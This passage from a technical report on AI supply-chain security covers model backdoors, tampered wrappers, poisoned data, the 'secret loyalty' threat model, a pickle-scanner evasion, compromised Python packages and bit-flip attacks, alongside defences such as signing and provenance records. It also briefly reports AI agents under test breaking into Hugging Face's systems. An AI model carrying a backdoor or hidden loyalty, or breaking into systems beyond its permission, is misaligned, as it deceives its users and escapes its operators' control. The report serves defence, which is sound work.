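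Microsoft reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the checkpoint with its unmodified original. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objected in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits does not show that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. These objections are fair, and preventing unauthorised edits matters more because a supplier can't count on finding them afterwards.

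### Tampering outside the weights

A supplier can fully protect the weights and still deliver a system that gives altered answers. A model runs inside a wrapper, a program that prepares each input, formats each output and reads its settings from configuration files. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) tested whether an attacker could republish an unmodified model with these surrounding files changed.

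The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and an accompanying configuration file contained two hashes. Each time the model produced an answer, the wrapper checked the marker against one hash and its own text against the other. It altered the answer only if both matched, which is why the attack is called conjunctive. Simpler versions built for comparison had the condition in only one of the files and were easy to detect by reading that file. In the full version, neither file looked suspicious by itself.

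The experiment tested harmless changes, such as an added notice or disclaimer, on fifteen language and vision-language models. The double check worked as designed every time, as expected of ordinary code that runs outside the model. In the main tests, on five of the models, the altered text came through in 91% to 100% of cases. File scanners and a content filter reduced this to between 68% and 80%. The rate also fell, to between 75% and 82%, when the model was signed but the wrapper was not, even though such a signature can't affect an unsigned wrapper. Part of the measured reduction therefore probably comes from how the tests displayed and read the answers, and the scanners may protect less than the figures suggest.

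Signing the complete package, including the wrapper and configuration, blocks the attack when someone republishes a tampered copy, but not when the original developer signs a tampered package. The attack also depends on a secret key in the settings of the customer's installation, which someone who uploads files to a model hub would not normally control. Still, suppliers have good reason to guard the wrapper and configuration files as carefully as the weights. In the drone, a configuration file might tell the flight software to ignore any "person" box with a confidence below 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.95 would make the drone ignore many people without changing the model's hash.

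### Bias without a trigger, and secret loyalties

An attacker who wants a modest but steady effect doesn't need a trigger. Banerjee, in an essay for the newsletter of the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, lists three ways to subvert a model: systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors, and sophisticated secret loyalties. Poisoned data could, for example, make a model consistently favour one government. In the subliminal learning experiments, training on lists of numbers gave a model a similarly steady but harmless preference for a particular animal.

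The motive may also be commercial. Suppose the inspection drone looks for cracked insulators on power lines, and an insulator manufacturer bribes the annotation firm to label a competitor's undamaged insulators as cracked. If the competitor's insulators appear in 5% of the pictures and the error rate on them rises from 4% to 14%, the detector's overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. The buyer would probably not notice that drop, but measuring accuracy separately for each make would clearly reveal the bias. A bias that needs no secret trigger shows up in ordinary use, so a tester who thinks of the right comparison can find it.

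Small biases require large tests. Take an assistant that recommends one of two equally good products, and should therefore choose each half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

*n* ≈ 2/δ²

independent questions. That is 200 questions for a shift of ten percentage points, but more than 2,000 for a shift of three. With real products, the tester also has to decide what an unbiased assistant would recommend. One product may be better, or simply more common in honestly collected text, so a measured preference does not by itself prove tampering.

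A model with a secret loyalty advances the interests of a hidden principal, which is a person or organisation, without telling its users. It would have to recognise situations in which it could help the principal and might act differently in each, so it would not need a fixed trigger or output. A tester who searches for one odd response, or for a shift in the average answer, could miss behaviour that is rare and varied. This threat applies to language models and agents that can understand their circumstances, not to object detectors that only draw bounding boxes.

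### Documented incidents

Researchers made all the backdoored models described above, and Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus. However, criminals have stolen the kind of access an attacker would need to change a model.

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that these versions collected credentials for cloud services, code repositories and the model hub Hugging Face. The package index quarantined the first version, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. Depending on their permissions, such credentials could let a thief replace a stored model checkpoint, though there is no report that anyone did so.

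In June 2026, a self-spreading program called Miasma infected more than 90 versions of 32 software packages. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that the attackers had hijacked the credentials an automated system used to publish the packages. The malicious versions therefore carried signatures under SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built.

Neither case involved altered weights. The public record is probably incomplete, though, because victims dislike admitting a compromise and, as Banerjee points out, the most successful sabotage never becomes public. Known incidents can't establish how common backdoored models are.

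### Controls on changes to a model

Suppliers can make unauthorised changes harder and leave records that an outsider can examine. The table sets out six controls. The last column omits malicious suppliers, who can bypass all six controls.

| Control | What the supplier does | Evidence for a verifier | Who can still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Lets only a few people and programs save or replace weights | Permission lists and storage records | An insider who has access, or an outsider who steals it |
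| Two-person approval | Starts a training job only after a second person approves it | Signed approvals that name the exact code, data and settings | Two insiders working together, or a subcontractor whose poisoned data neither reviewer notices |
| Isolated training | Uses machines that accept only approved inputs and cannot reach the internet | Machine settings and network records | A subcontractor whose poisoned delivery has passed approval |
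| Tamper-evident log | Records each change in a form that reveals later rewriting | The log, plus an independent copy of its latest hash | An insider or outsider who acts through a legitimate account |
| Recorded parentage | Notes which files and which training job produced each checkpoint | Hashes to compare with the files | A subcontractor whose component had a backdoor on arrival |
| Insider vetting | Checks staff before giving them access, and again later | Confirmation that the checks took place | An outsider with stolen credentials, or an insider with a clean record |

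The first two controls work best together. Suppose that each person with write access has a 0.5% chance per year of turning malicious or losing their credentials to an attacker. With *n* such people, the chance that at least one of them becomes a danger is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>*n*</sup>,

which is about 18% for 40 people and 2% for four. If every change needs two people, an attacker has to control at least two. The chance of that is 1.7% among 40 people and about 0.015% among four. The percentages are invented and assume that each person's risk is separate. One malicious package installed on everybody's computer would break that assumption.

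Programs with write access belong on the list too. If four trusted engineers and a dozen automated jobs can overwrite a supplier's checkpoints, the supplier has sixteen writers to protect. The code in the agent-framework package copied stored passwords and also requested new access tokens from cloud services, although nobody has confirmed that it received any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens is itself a credential, so replacing the stolen passwords is not enough.

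A second person's approval helps only if that person can check the change. A reviewer can read a change to the training code or settings line by line, but can't do the same for a billion documents or a list of changed weights. Weights therefore need a stricter rule, under which nobody edits a checkpoint by hand and the storage system accepts only files that come from an approved training job. An insider then couldn't use Lazarus on the stored file, and would have to hide the edit in code that a colleague reviews.

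The reviewers also need to decide where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that for certain simple models, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. The drone manufacturer and its contractor could each contribute a number and combine the two into the starting value, or seed, of the random number generator. The contractor would have to commit to its number before seeing the manufacturer's, for example by choosing a long random number and sending a hash of it. This stops the contractor from choosing random numbers that suit it, but only if someone can check that the job used the agreed seed.

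Isolation keeps unapproved code out of a training run and limits what it can do if it gets in. Paulsen recommends installing software from an internal store of approved versions, deleting the build environment after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to any address not on an approved list. With these measures, the second malicious version of agent-framework would have reached a training machine only if someone at the supplier had approved it. Isolation does not stop poisoned training data, which need no network connection and affect the model through training, just as clean data do.

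A log becomes tamper-evident when each entry includes a hash of everything before it. If *H* is the hash function and *eₙ* the *n*th entry, the supplier computes

*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *eₙ*).

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the contractor sends the drone manufacturer the latest hash each week, it can't rewrite last month's records undetected, because the new hashes wouldn't match the one the manufacturer holds. The contractor could still show different logs to different customers, unless they compare hashes. The method also doesn't detect events that the supplier left out or entries that were false when written. In the Miasma case, the hijacked publishing system would have entered the malicious packages in such a log as normal releases.

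Parentage records are useful even when nobody suspects the supplier. For each checkpoint, they list the hashes of the parent checkpoint, data, code and settings, along with the approvals. An adapter's record names its base model, and a merged model's record names all its parents. If someone later finds a backdoor in the base model, the drone manufacturer can work out which of its releases descend from that model and which drones to update. The records also identify the original needed for the comparison that Microsoft recommends. But matching hashes do not prove that the training job described in the record turned the parent into the child.

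Vetting provides the least evidence about any particular model. A supplier can show that it checked its staff, and an auditor may confirm this, but privacy rules can prevent customers from seeing the results. A check before hiring also can't show whether someone will later get into debt, fall out with the company or be threatened. Vetting is most useful for the few people who could defeat the other controls, such as the administrators who grant write access and maintain the log. A supplier can depend less on these administrators by giving the two jobs to different people, so that whoever grants improper access can't also erase the record of it.

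## How do model files, software packages and hardware let attackers in?

Restricting who can change a checkpoint protects the weights in it, but an attacker can still get in through the file that stores them, the software that handles them, or the chip that computes with them.

People use "malicious model" for two different things, though one file can be both. A malicious model file contains code that runs when somebody loads the file. That code attacks the computer, often an engineer's workstation or a training server, before the model has processed any input. A backdoored model loads harmlessly and misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger. If an engineer at the drone manufacturer opens a malicious file, attackers may steal the company's passwords that afternoon, whereas a backdoored model does no harm until a drone encounters the trigger, perhaps years later.

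### Why loading a model can run code

Most machine learning developers work in Python, whose standard format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include calling a function named in the file. Normally this function builds an array of weights, but an attacker can instead name one that runs system commands, and the program loading the file will call it.

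Checkpoints from PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, have traditionally contained pickle files. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked any function not on a short approved list when loading these files. The same release fixed a flaw in this restricted mode that had let a specially made file run code.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that loading a model file cannot run code hidden in it. The format has no instruction for calling a function. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a plain-text header, which lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights. Everything after the header is raw numbers. A loader can calculate each block's size from the header and reject a file whose contents don't match. For example, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each must take up exactly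 33,554,432 bytes.

A carelessly written loader can still be dangerous. In 2024, Databricks researchers found memory errors in the code that read GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. An attacker could have exploited them with a crafted file. A buyer can, however, check that a file is in safetensors format without trusting the supplier, which is possible with few other security measures in the AI supply chain.

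Safetensors does not check the values of a model's weights, so it does not stop a backdoor stored in them. It also does not protect the other files that come with a model. Many models on public hubs include Python programs that define an unusual architecture, and these run on the user's machine if the user allows it. The settings and wrapper code that Arif and colleagues tampered with are also outside the weight file.

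Converting an old pickle checkpoint to safetensors needs care, because the converter has to load the pickle first. Code in a malicious file could alter the weights during loading, and the converter would still produce a valid safetensors file. The manufacturer should convert the checkpoint with the restricted loader, on an isolated machine that it erases afterwards.

### How nullifAI got past the scanner

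Model hubs scan uploaded pickle files for dangerous functions. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models on Hugging Face that had passed this scan even though they contained code that would give an outsider control of any computer that loaded them. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

The files exploited two differences between the scanner and an ordinary loader. They were compressed in a different format from usual, which the scanner did not unpack properly, and they were damaged partway through. When the scanner reached the damage, it reported an error but raised no alarm. A pickle loader runs instructions in order, so it had already run the harmful ones before it reached the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report, and the scanner's developers changed it to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models were more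 likely a test of the technique than an attack on real users.

The compression trick may have spread since. In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) used the name nullifAI for a campaign that had reportedly affected hundreds of models on Hugging Face. It could not identify the research team behind the claim, so the number is weak evidence. Tech Jacks Solutions also listed an April flaw involving pickle in LeRobot, a robotics library.

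Checking model files against a list of known dangerous functions is a weak defence even when the scanner reads every file correctly, because Python has thousands of functions and an attacker needs only one that the list omits. A hub that accepted only formats that store just weights would not need the list, but it would have to reject many older models.

### Two compromised packages

A model needs other software to run, and most of that software comes from public package indexes such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Two attacks on AI packages on PyPI in 2026 are unusually well documented.

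LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. On 24 March an attacker published two versions of it that stole credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and quarantine took about as long again. According to the developers' own account, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the packages were online for only about 40 minutes. Willison (2026) cites a third figure, from the programmer Daniel Hnyk, of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best of the three, because PyPI runs the package index and published them nine days after the attack. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, since one automated system may download a package many times.

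The attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy and always fetched the latest version. Akamai (2026) traces the start of the campaign to an access token stolen from Trivy's developers about three weeks before the attackers were reported to have used it. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's founders name two causes besides the unpinned scanner. All build steps shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing new releases were permanently stored there, so the compromised scanner could read them.

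LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also compared earlier releases with the public source code they were supposed to come from. Anyone can repeat this comparison, so it is good evidence. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced a clean version from a rebuilt release system.

The malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework were online for a much shorter time on 17 November. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined the first version after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. TechRadar estimates around 150 downloads from the package's average rate. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz, gives a better limit on the damage. The thief had the stolen data sent to a free public web service, which captured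 at most 50 requests. Each request could contain working passwords for a company's cloud.

The malicious code was not in the project's public source code, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. Read found that the first bad version also lacked the companion files of a normal release, which suggests that someone uploaded it directly to PyPI. Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got permission to do so.

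In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft told affected users to treat their machines as compromised, replace every credential those machines could reach, and rebuild them from a clean image. Removing the package was not enough, because the malicious code ran whenever Python started and might already have sent out the data it stole. Eight days after the attack, Microsoft was still keeping the project's code repository offline and could not say when it would return.

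### From a stolen credential to an altered model

Suppose an engineer at the fine-tuning contractor installs the bad version of the agent framework. The malware copies a Hugging Face token from her machine. If the token has write access, the attacker can upload a changed checkpoint under the contractor's name. The drone manufacturer's build system fetches the newest checkpoint every week, so it downloads the changed one, and the production line installs it.

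Attackers have already completed the equivalent steps with software. Credentials from Trivy led to the bad LiteLLM releases. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, reporting linked credentials stolen in an attack on 11 May 2026 to a tampered programming tool that the same attackers published on 18 May through an account with a verified publisher's badge. The published accounts of the LiteLLM and agent-framework attacks report no altered model. Publishing an altered model is technically no harder than publishing a bad package, but attackers can sell stolen cloud passwords quickly, whereas they can profit from a backdoored detector only if someone has a use for it.

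The attackers reportedly used the Trivy token weeks after it was stolen, so a supplier that discovers a theft has to check every checkpoint saved since the credential was first exposed.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in changed any models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a model hub. Mitchell (2026), in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*, reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset in the hub's data-processing pipeline. A malicious dataset can therefore compromise the software that processes it, as well as the model trained on it.

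Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It later published a 23-page report to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026).

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorised changes to its code or automated workflows. It also found no unauthorised container images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs) or software packages among those it had shipped, and no writes to the database on the machines it examined. Dubach notes that these findings are limited by where the company looked. Finding no bad packages does not show that the intruders were unable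 to publish one.

Hugging Face did the checking after its own systems were breached, and most of its customers have to take its word. Developers have a more reliable test for individual models if they stored hashes of their files elsewhere before July. They can download the files again and compare the hashes, and a match shows that nobody has changed those files. Customers who recorded hashes when they first downloaded a model can do the same.

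### The claim that most incidents hit ordinary software

Jaushin Lee, head of the security company Zentera Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* that most active incidents hit developers' everyday tools and open-source packages, while manipulated weights appear mainly in research and conference demonstrations. Lee has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells network segmentation, the remedy he recommends, but the public record supports him. The best documented attacks on AI suppliers in 2026 stole credentials through packages, and even nullifAI put conventional malware in a model file without changing the model's behaviour.

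But some kinds of attack are much easier to find than others. Users noticed the malicious LiteLLM code in just over an hour because it was readable text that did suspicious things. A backdoor in a model's weights gives no such sign. Even if attackers had planted as many backdoored models as malicious packages, the public record would consist almost entirely of the packages, so Lee's claim describes only the known incidents.

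A supplier has good reason to start with its software packages and credentials. Securing them also protects the weights, because stealing a credential is one of the easiest ways to reach the weights. It would be a mistake for a company to spend its whole security budget searching checkpoints for backdoors while letting its build system automatically install the newest version of every package.

### Containing a bad package

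Pinning means asking for one exact version of a package instead of the newest. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, based on the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because its developers had pinned everything in it. The safest way to pin packages is with a lock file, which also records a hash for each package, so a changed file with the same version number fails the check.

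Pinned versions have to change eventually, so PyPI recommends a cooldown, during which the installer ignores any package less than, say, three days old. Both attacks were over within hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. If everybody waits, nobody will discover the malware, but security companies that scan new packages partly solve this problem, and three of them caught the agent-framework versions. A supplier also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which an attacker could try to imitate. A short wait helps much less for models, since nobody is likely to notice a backdoor in three days.

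An internal mirror, the supplier's own store of approved packages, also lets builds continue when a source disappears. ONNX Runtime, which runs models on phones, servers and small devices, disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub on 17 November. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft ONNX Runtime sparisce da GitHub* (2026) reports no public evidence of a link with the agent-framework attack. Builds that fetched the source from GitHub could fail, while those with a stored copy could continue. However, a mirror can also preserve malware. Taylor warns that removing a package from PyPI does not delete copies already in mirrors and caches, so users have to search for them.

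Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature gives an approved build system a token for immediate use, so the environment holds no permanent password. This would have removed the passwords that the compromised scanner found at LiteLLM. It is less effective against malware that requests new tokens, as the agent-framework code tried to do. According to Help Net Security, the security company StepSecurity also warned that changing stored passwords does not cancel identity tokens a cloud service has already issued.

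Deleting a build machine after each job also removes any malware that would have run at the next start. The machine also needs to be separate from those used for other jobs. LiteLLM now plans to run its tests, security scans and publishing in different environments, so that a compromised scanner can't read the publishing credentials.

Restricting outbound traffic helps when other defenses have failed. The agent-framework malware could send its data to only one outside address, so a list of approved destinations would have stopped it. The list has to name exact addresses, because the LiteLLM malware used one that contained the product's name, and a hurried administrator might have approved it. A thief can also send data through a service that the supplier has to allow, such as its code-hosting site.

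A customer can verify some of this itself by inspecting a lock file, recomputing the hashes and comparing an open-source package with its source code. It needs an auditor to check whether the supplier deletes its build machines or blocks traffic, because it can't see that from outside.

### Firmware and drivers

When the drone starts, its processor runs firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. An attacker who replaces the firmware can change the model after every other check has passed.

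Verified boot is the usual defence. The manufacturer stores a public key, or the key's hash, in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite. At power-on, a small permanent program uses the key to check the signature on the first stage of firmware. That stage checks the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can check the applications. If a signature is wrong, the drone stops or starts a recovery copy. The device also needs a version counter that only goes up, so that it can reject old versions that have known flaws but still carry valid signatures.

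Manufacturers can easily leave the model out of the verified boot chain, because they like to update models often and may store them apart from the operating system, in an area that verified boot does not cover. An assessor can check this without trusting the manufacturer by changing one byte of the model file on a spare drone and seeing whether the drone still loads it. If the drone does not load the altered file, the model is protected against outsiders, but anyone with the signing key can still install a bad model. An error in the chip's permanent program may also be impossible to repair.

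The accelerator, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, needs a driver, which usually has extensive access to the machine's memory. A flaw in the driver can break the separation between programs. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that on some graphics chips from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read data left behind by another, enough to reconstruct a language model's answers. Later that year Wiz found a flaw in Nvidia software for running isolated programs on graphics chips that could let a malicious program take over the whole server, including any model weights stored there. Trusted execution environments aim to protect a computation even if the server has been taken over, but they depend on the chip itself being secure.

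### Bit flips in memory

The weights can also change after the device has loaded them. Memory cells hold electric charges, and radiation or a hardware fault can turn a 0 into a 1. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker causes such flips on purpose by running a program that rapidly and repeatedly reads neighbouring rows of memory.

The effect depends on which bit changes. A 32-bit number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into

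0.5 × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸,

and the layer's output becomes useless. In a signed 8-bit number, as in the drone's quantised model, the worst single flip moves the weight by 128 steps on a scale of 256. That is a large error but a bounded one, and the network may tolerate it.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card, in an attack they named GPUHammer. A single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. A drop that large is easy to notice, but Rakin and colleagues had shown in 2020 that flipping chosen bits can also plant a backdoor. Changing 84 of the 88 million bits in an 8-bit image classifier made it give the attacker's answer on 92% of pictures containing the trigger. The experiment assumed the attacker could flip exactly those bits, and an attacker on real hardware has much less control.

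Checking the model file's hash at start-up misses these changes because the file stays the same. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair a single flipped bit in a group and usually detect two. Turning it on slowed models by up to about 10% on the card in the Toronto experiment. A method with less overhead for a small device is to hash the weights in memory at intervals and reload them if the hash differs, since the weights should not change while the model is in use.

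### Updating devices in the field

Devices such as drones need updates to fix flaws in drivers and models, but attackers can also get in through the update server. The devices should therefore accept only signed updates, and the manufacturer should keep the signing key off the server, ideally on hardware without a network connection. An attacker who takes over the server could then withhold updates but not forge them.

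Carmakers can use a more elaborate framework, Uptane, which requires two sources to approve vehicle updates. One source lists all the genuine software images and signs the list with keys kept offline, and the other decides which image each car should install. An attacker who takes over only the second source can't install forged software, but may be able to send a car the wrong genuine image.

A valid update can also be faulty, so the manufacturer can send it to a few dozen drones first and keep the previous version on each device. Each drone installs the new model on the ground and goes back to the old one if the new model draws the wrong bounding boxes on a small set of test pictures. This test will catch a damaged file or a bad conversion, but probably not a backdoor.

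Industrial equipment is harder to keep up to date. A machine may run for twenty years, outlasting its chip supplier's driver support, and its owner may allow updates only during a yearly shutdown. Many factories also keep such machines off the internet. This blocks remote attackers, but a technician has to bring updates on a laptop, which needs the same protection as an update server.

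## What do signatures and bills of materials prove about a model?

The drone manufacturer can make its drones reject any update without a valid digital signature, and it can ask its suppliers to sign what they deliver. Many suppliers also offer a bill of materials, which lists what went into a model. A signature is strong evidence of who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but a bill of materials is usually only as reliable as the person who wrote it.

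### Signing a model step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard format for model signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. The signer's program first computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. It then writes the names and hashes into a list called a manifest. If *H* is the hash function and *F*₁ to *Fₙ* are the files, the manifest is

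*M* = (name₁, *H*(*F*₁)), …, (name*ₙ*, *H*(*Fₙ*)).

Next, the program signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer holds:

σ = Sign(private key, *M*).

The signature σ goes into a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The signer can also record σ in a public log. Before loading the model, the customer's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the manifest, and uses the signer's public key to check that σ is a valid signature of *M*.

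A single signature can cover weights, settings and other files, including a wrapper like the one Arif and colleagues tampered with. They note that suppliers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole package, and that people there treat templates and settings as code they may edit.

### One altered model that fails the check and one that passes

Suppose the fine-tuning contractor delivers a checkpoint in four weight files and signs the manifest. Somebody then changes one bit in the third file. The manufacturer's program gets these results (the shortened hashes are invented):

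| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the delivered file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights-1 | 3fa1…90c2 | 3fa1…90c2 | Match |
| weights-2 | b80e…417d | b80e…417d | Match |
| weights-3 | 77b0…d61e | e94c…035a | No match |
| weights-4 | 0c5d…aa83 | 0c5d…aa83 | Match |

The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the hash's bits. The check fails even if the altered bit makes no noticeable difference to the model. An attacker could write the new hash into the manifest, but the contractor's signature would then no longer match the manifest.

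If an insider at the contractor edits a few neurons before signing, as in Microsoft's Lazarus technique, the signing program hashes the edited files. All four hashes then match, the signature is valid, and the manufacturer installs a backdoored model.

A third attacker could replace the files and sign the new manifest with a different key. The signature would be valid, so the manufacturer also has to check whose it is. IBM, which signs some of its Granite language models, tells users to check for a specific IBM address. NVIDIA tells users to download the public certificate from the same service as the model and signature. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three. A customer can avoid this by saving the certificate in advance or getting it through another channel.

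### Signing without a permanent key

Many signers use Sigstore, a free signing service. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a temporary key. The signer's program signs the manifest, records the signature in Sigstore's public log and discards the key. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021.

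The log lets a customer confirm that the signer used the certificate before it expired. Its operators arrange the entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 27 for a log of 100 million. The contractor can also watch the log for signatures made in its name without its knowledge.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's case study *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has also integrated OMS. There seems to be no current count of how many published models are signed. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on Hugging Face, but before OMS existed. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an earlier study that found records of origin on Hugging Face mostly incomplete and rarely signed.

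A signature is useful only if somebody checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), customers still have to check NVIDIA's signatures by hand when they download a model. The paper describes one tool, which Red Hat distributes, that makes a server verify selected models before starting them.

Open-source developers seem to check models very little. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading them could run hidden code. It found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in public GitHub code, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in 1,239 online applications. One text classifier with more than 655,000 downloads had 24 descendants, only four of which had moved to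 the safetensors format.

Nguyen and colleagues then analysed 1,156 Python files to find the most common ways of loading these models. None of the patterns included a hash check or any other check of the model's origin. When the code tested a condition before loading, it was usually a practical one, such as whether a saved copy already existed.

These results probably overstate the problem somewhat. The most frequently mentioned model was a Hugging Face test file, and a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The method also keeps only frequent patterns, so it could miss checks that only a few careful developers write. Some companies also verify files before their code runs. Even so, checking is clearly not routine among developers who use flagged models.

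### Signed records of how a model was made

A supplier can also sign a statement about how it made the file. The widely used in-toto format ties each statement to a particular file by name and hash, according to its *Statement layer specification*. The contractor might state that it made the checkpoint from a particular base model and set of photographs. If the integrator lists the same checkpoint as the starting file in its own statement, the manufacturer can trace the model from one company to the next.

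SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies how much protection a record of this kind should have. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record identifies the system that did the build, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components. SLSA was designed for software, but its build levels can be applied to a training run:

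| Level | What SLSA requires | For the contractor's training run | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The contractor delivers only a checkpoint | The manufacturer knows nothing about its origin |
| 1 | A record of the build | The contractor lists the code, data, settings and base model | Anyone at the contractor can write a false record |
| 2 | A hosted build service that creates and signs the record | The training service signs the record, so an engineer can't quietly edit it | Malicious training code might reach the signing key |
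| 3 | A service that isolates builds and keeps the key away from them | Training code can't read the key or interfere with another job | The service's operator can still cheat, and the inputs may be poisoned |

An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required two-person review, but version 1.0 dropped it in 2023. Even at level 3, the manufacturer has to trust whoever runs the training service, which may be the contractor itself. An attacker who takes over the service can also get valid signatures for malicious files, as happened in the Miasma attack.

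The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the training record list each data source's version, origin and hash, the number of tokens, and every processing step. It also recommends protecting the proportions in which the sources were mixed, because changing them could bias the model without altering any document. Each checkpoint should carry a signature that the next team verifies before continuing training.

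### Why ordinary software tools fall short

The most reliable way to check a software build record is to repeat the build. If an independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and gets an identical file, the original build system did not add anything. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this check fails for trained models because training is non-deterministic, so two untampered runs produce different weights.

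One cause is rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. A graphics chip adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. The differences are tiny at first but grow over millions of training steps. If the manufacturer repeated the contractor's training and got a different hash, it couldn't tell whether the contractor had cheated. Suppliers can remove some of this variation, which matters for proving how they trained a model, but doing so has drawbacks.

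A second difficulty is behavioural coupling, where one component depends on how another behaves but no file records the dependency. A new model for the drone may detect people just as well as the old one but assign them confidence scores below the flight software's threshold. Both components have valid signatures, yet the drone now ignores people it used to avoid. A package manager can check version numbers but cannot detect this mismatch.

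Customers of online models have even less control, because the supplier can change the model without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between two versions released three months apart. Developers could still use the older version for a while, but only because OpenAI chose to keep offering it.

A model can also have several parents. A merged model inherits from every model merged into it, and a model trained to imitate another inherits from both its teacher and the training data. A SLSA record can list the hashes of many inputs, so Cesarano and Monperrus seem to overstate the problem when they say that in-toto and SLSA can't represent this. They argue more convincingly that nobody connects the records held by different companies. When researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual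 abuse in the LAION-5B dataset in 2023, no system could list all the models trained on it.

To measure the software involved, Cesarano and Monperrus chose 48 open-source projects that could together form a complete AI system. The projects directly declared 4,664 dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages, and all the code together ran to about 392 million lines. A real system might need fewer of these projects, but the study also missed some packages because it did not trace indirect dependencies in C and C++.

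### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest repeating the steps that always give the same result, such as quantisation, and using other kinds of evidence only for training. This would help the drone manufacturer because the contractor signs the full-size checkpoint, but the drone runs the integrator's compressed copy. The integrator's signature would not prove that the copy came from the contractor's checkpoint, so the manufacturer needs to repeat the compression and compare hashes.

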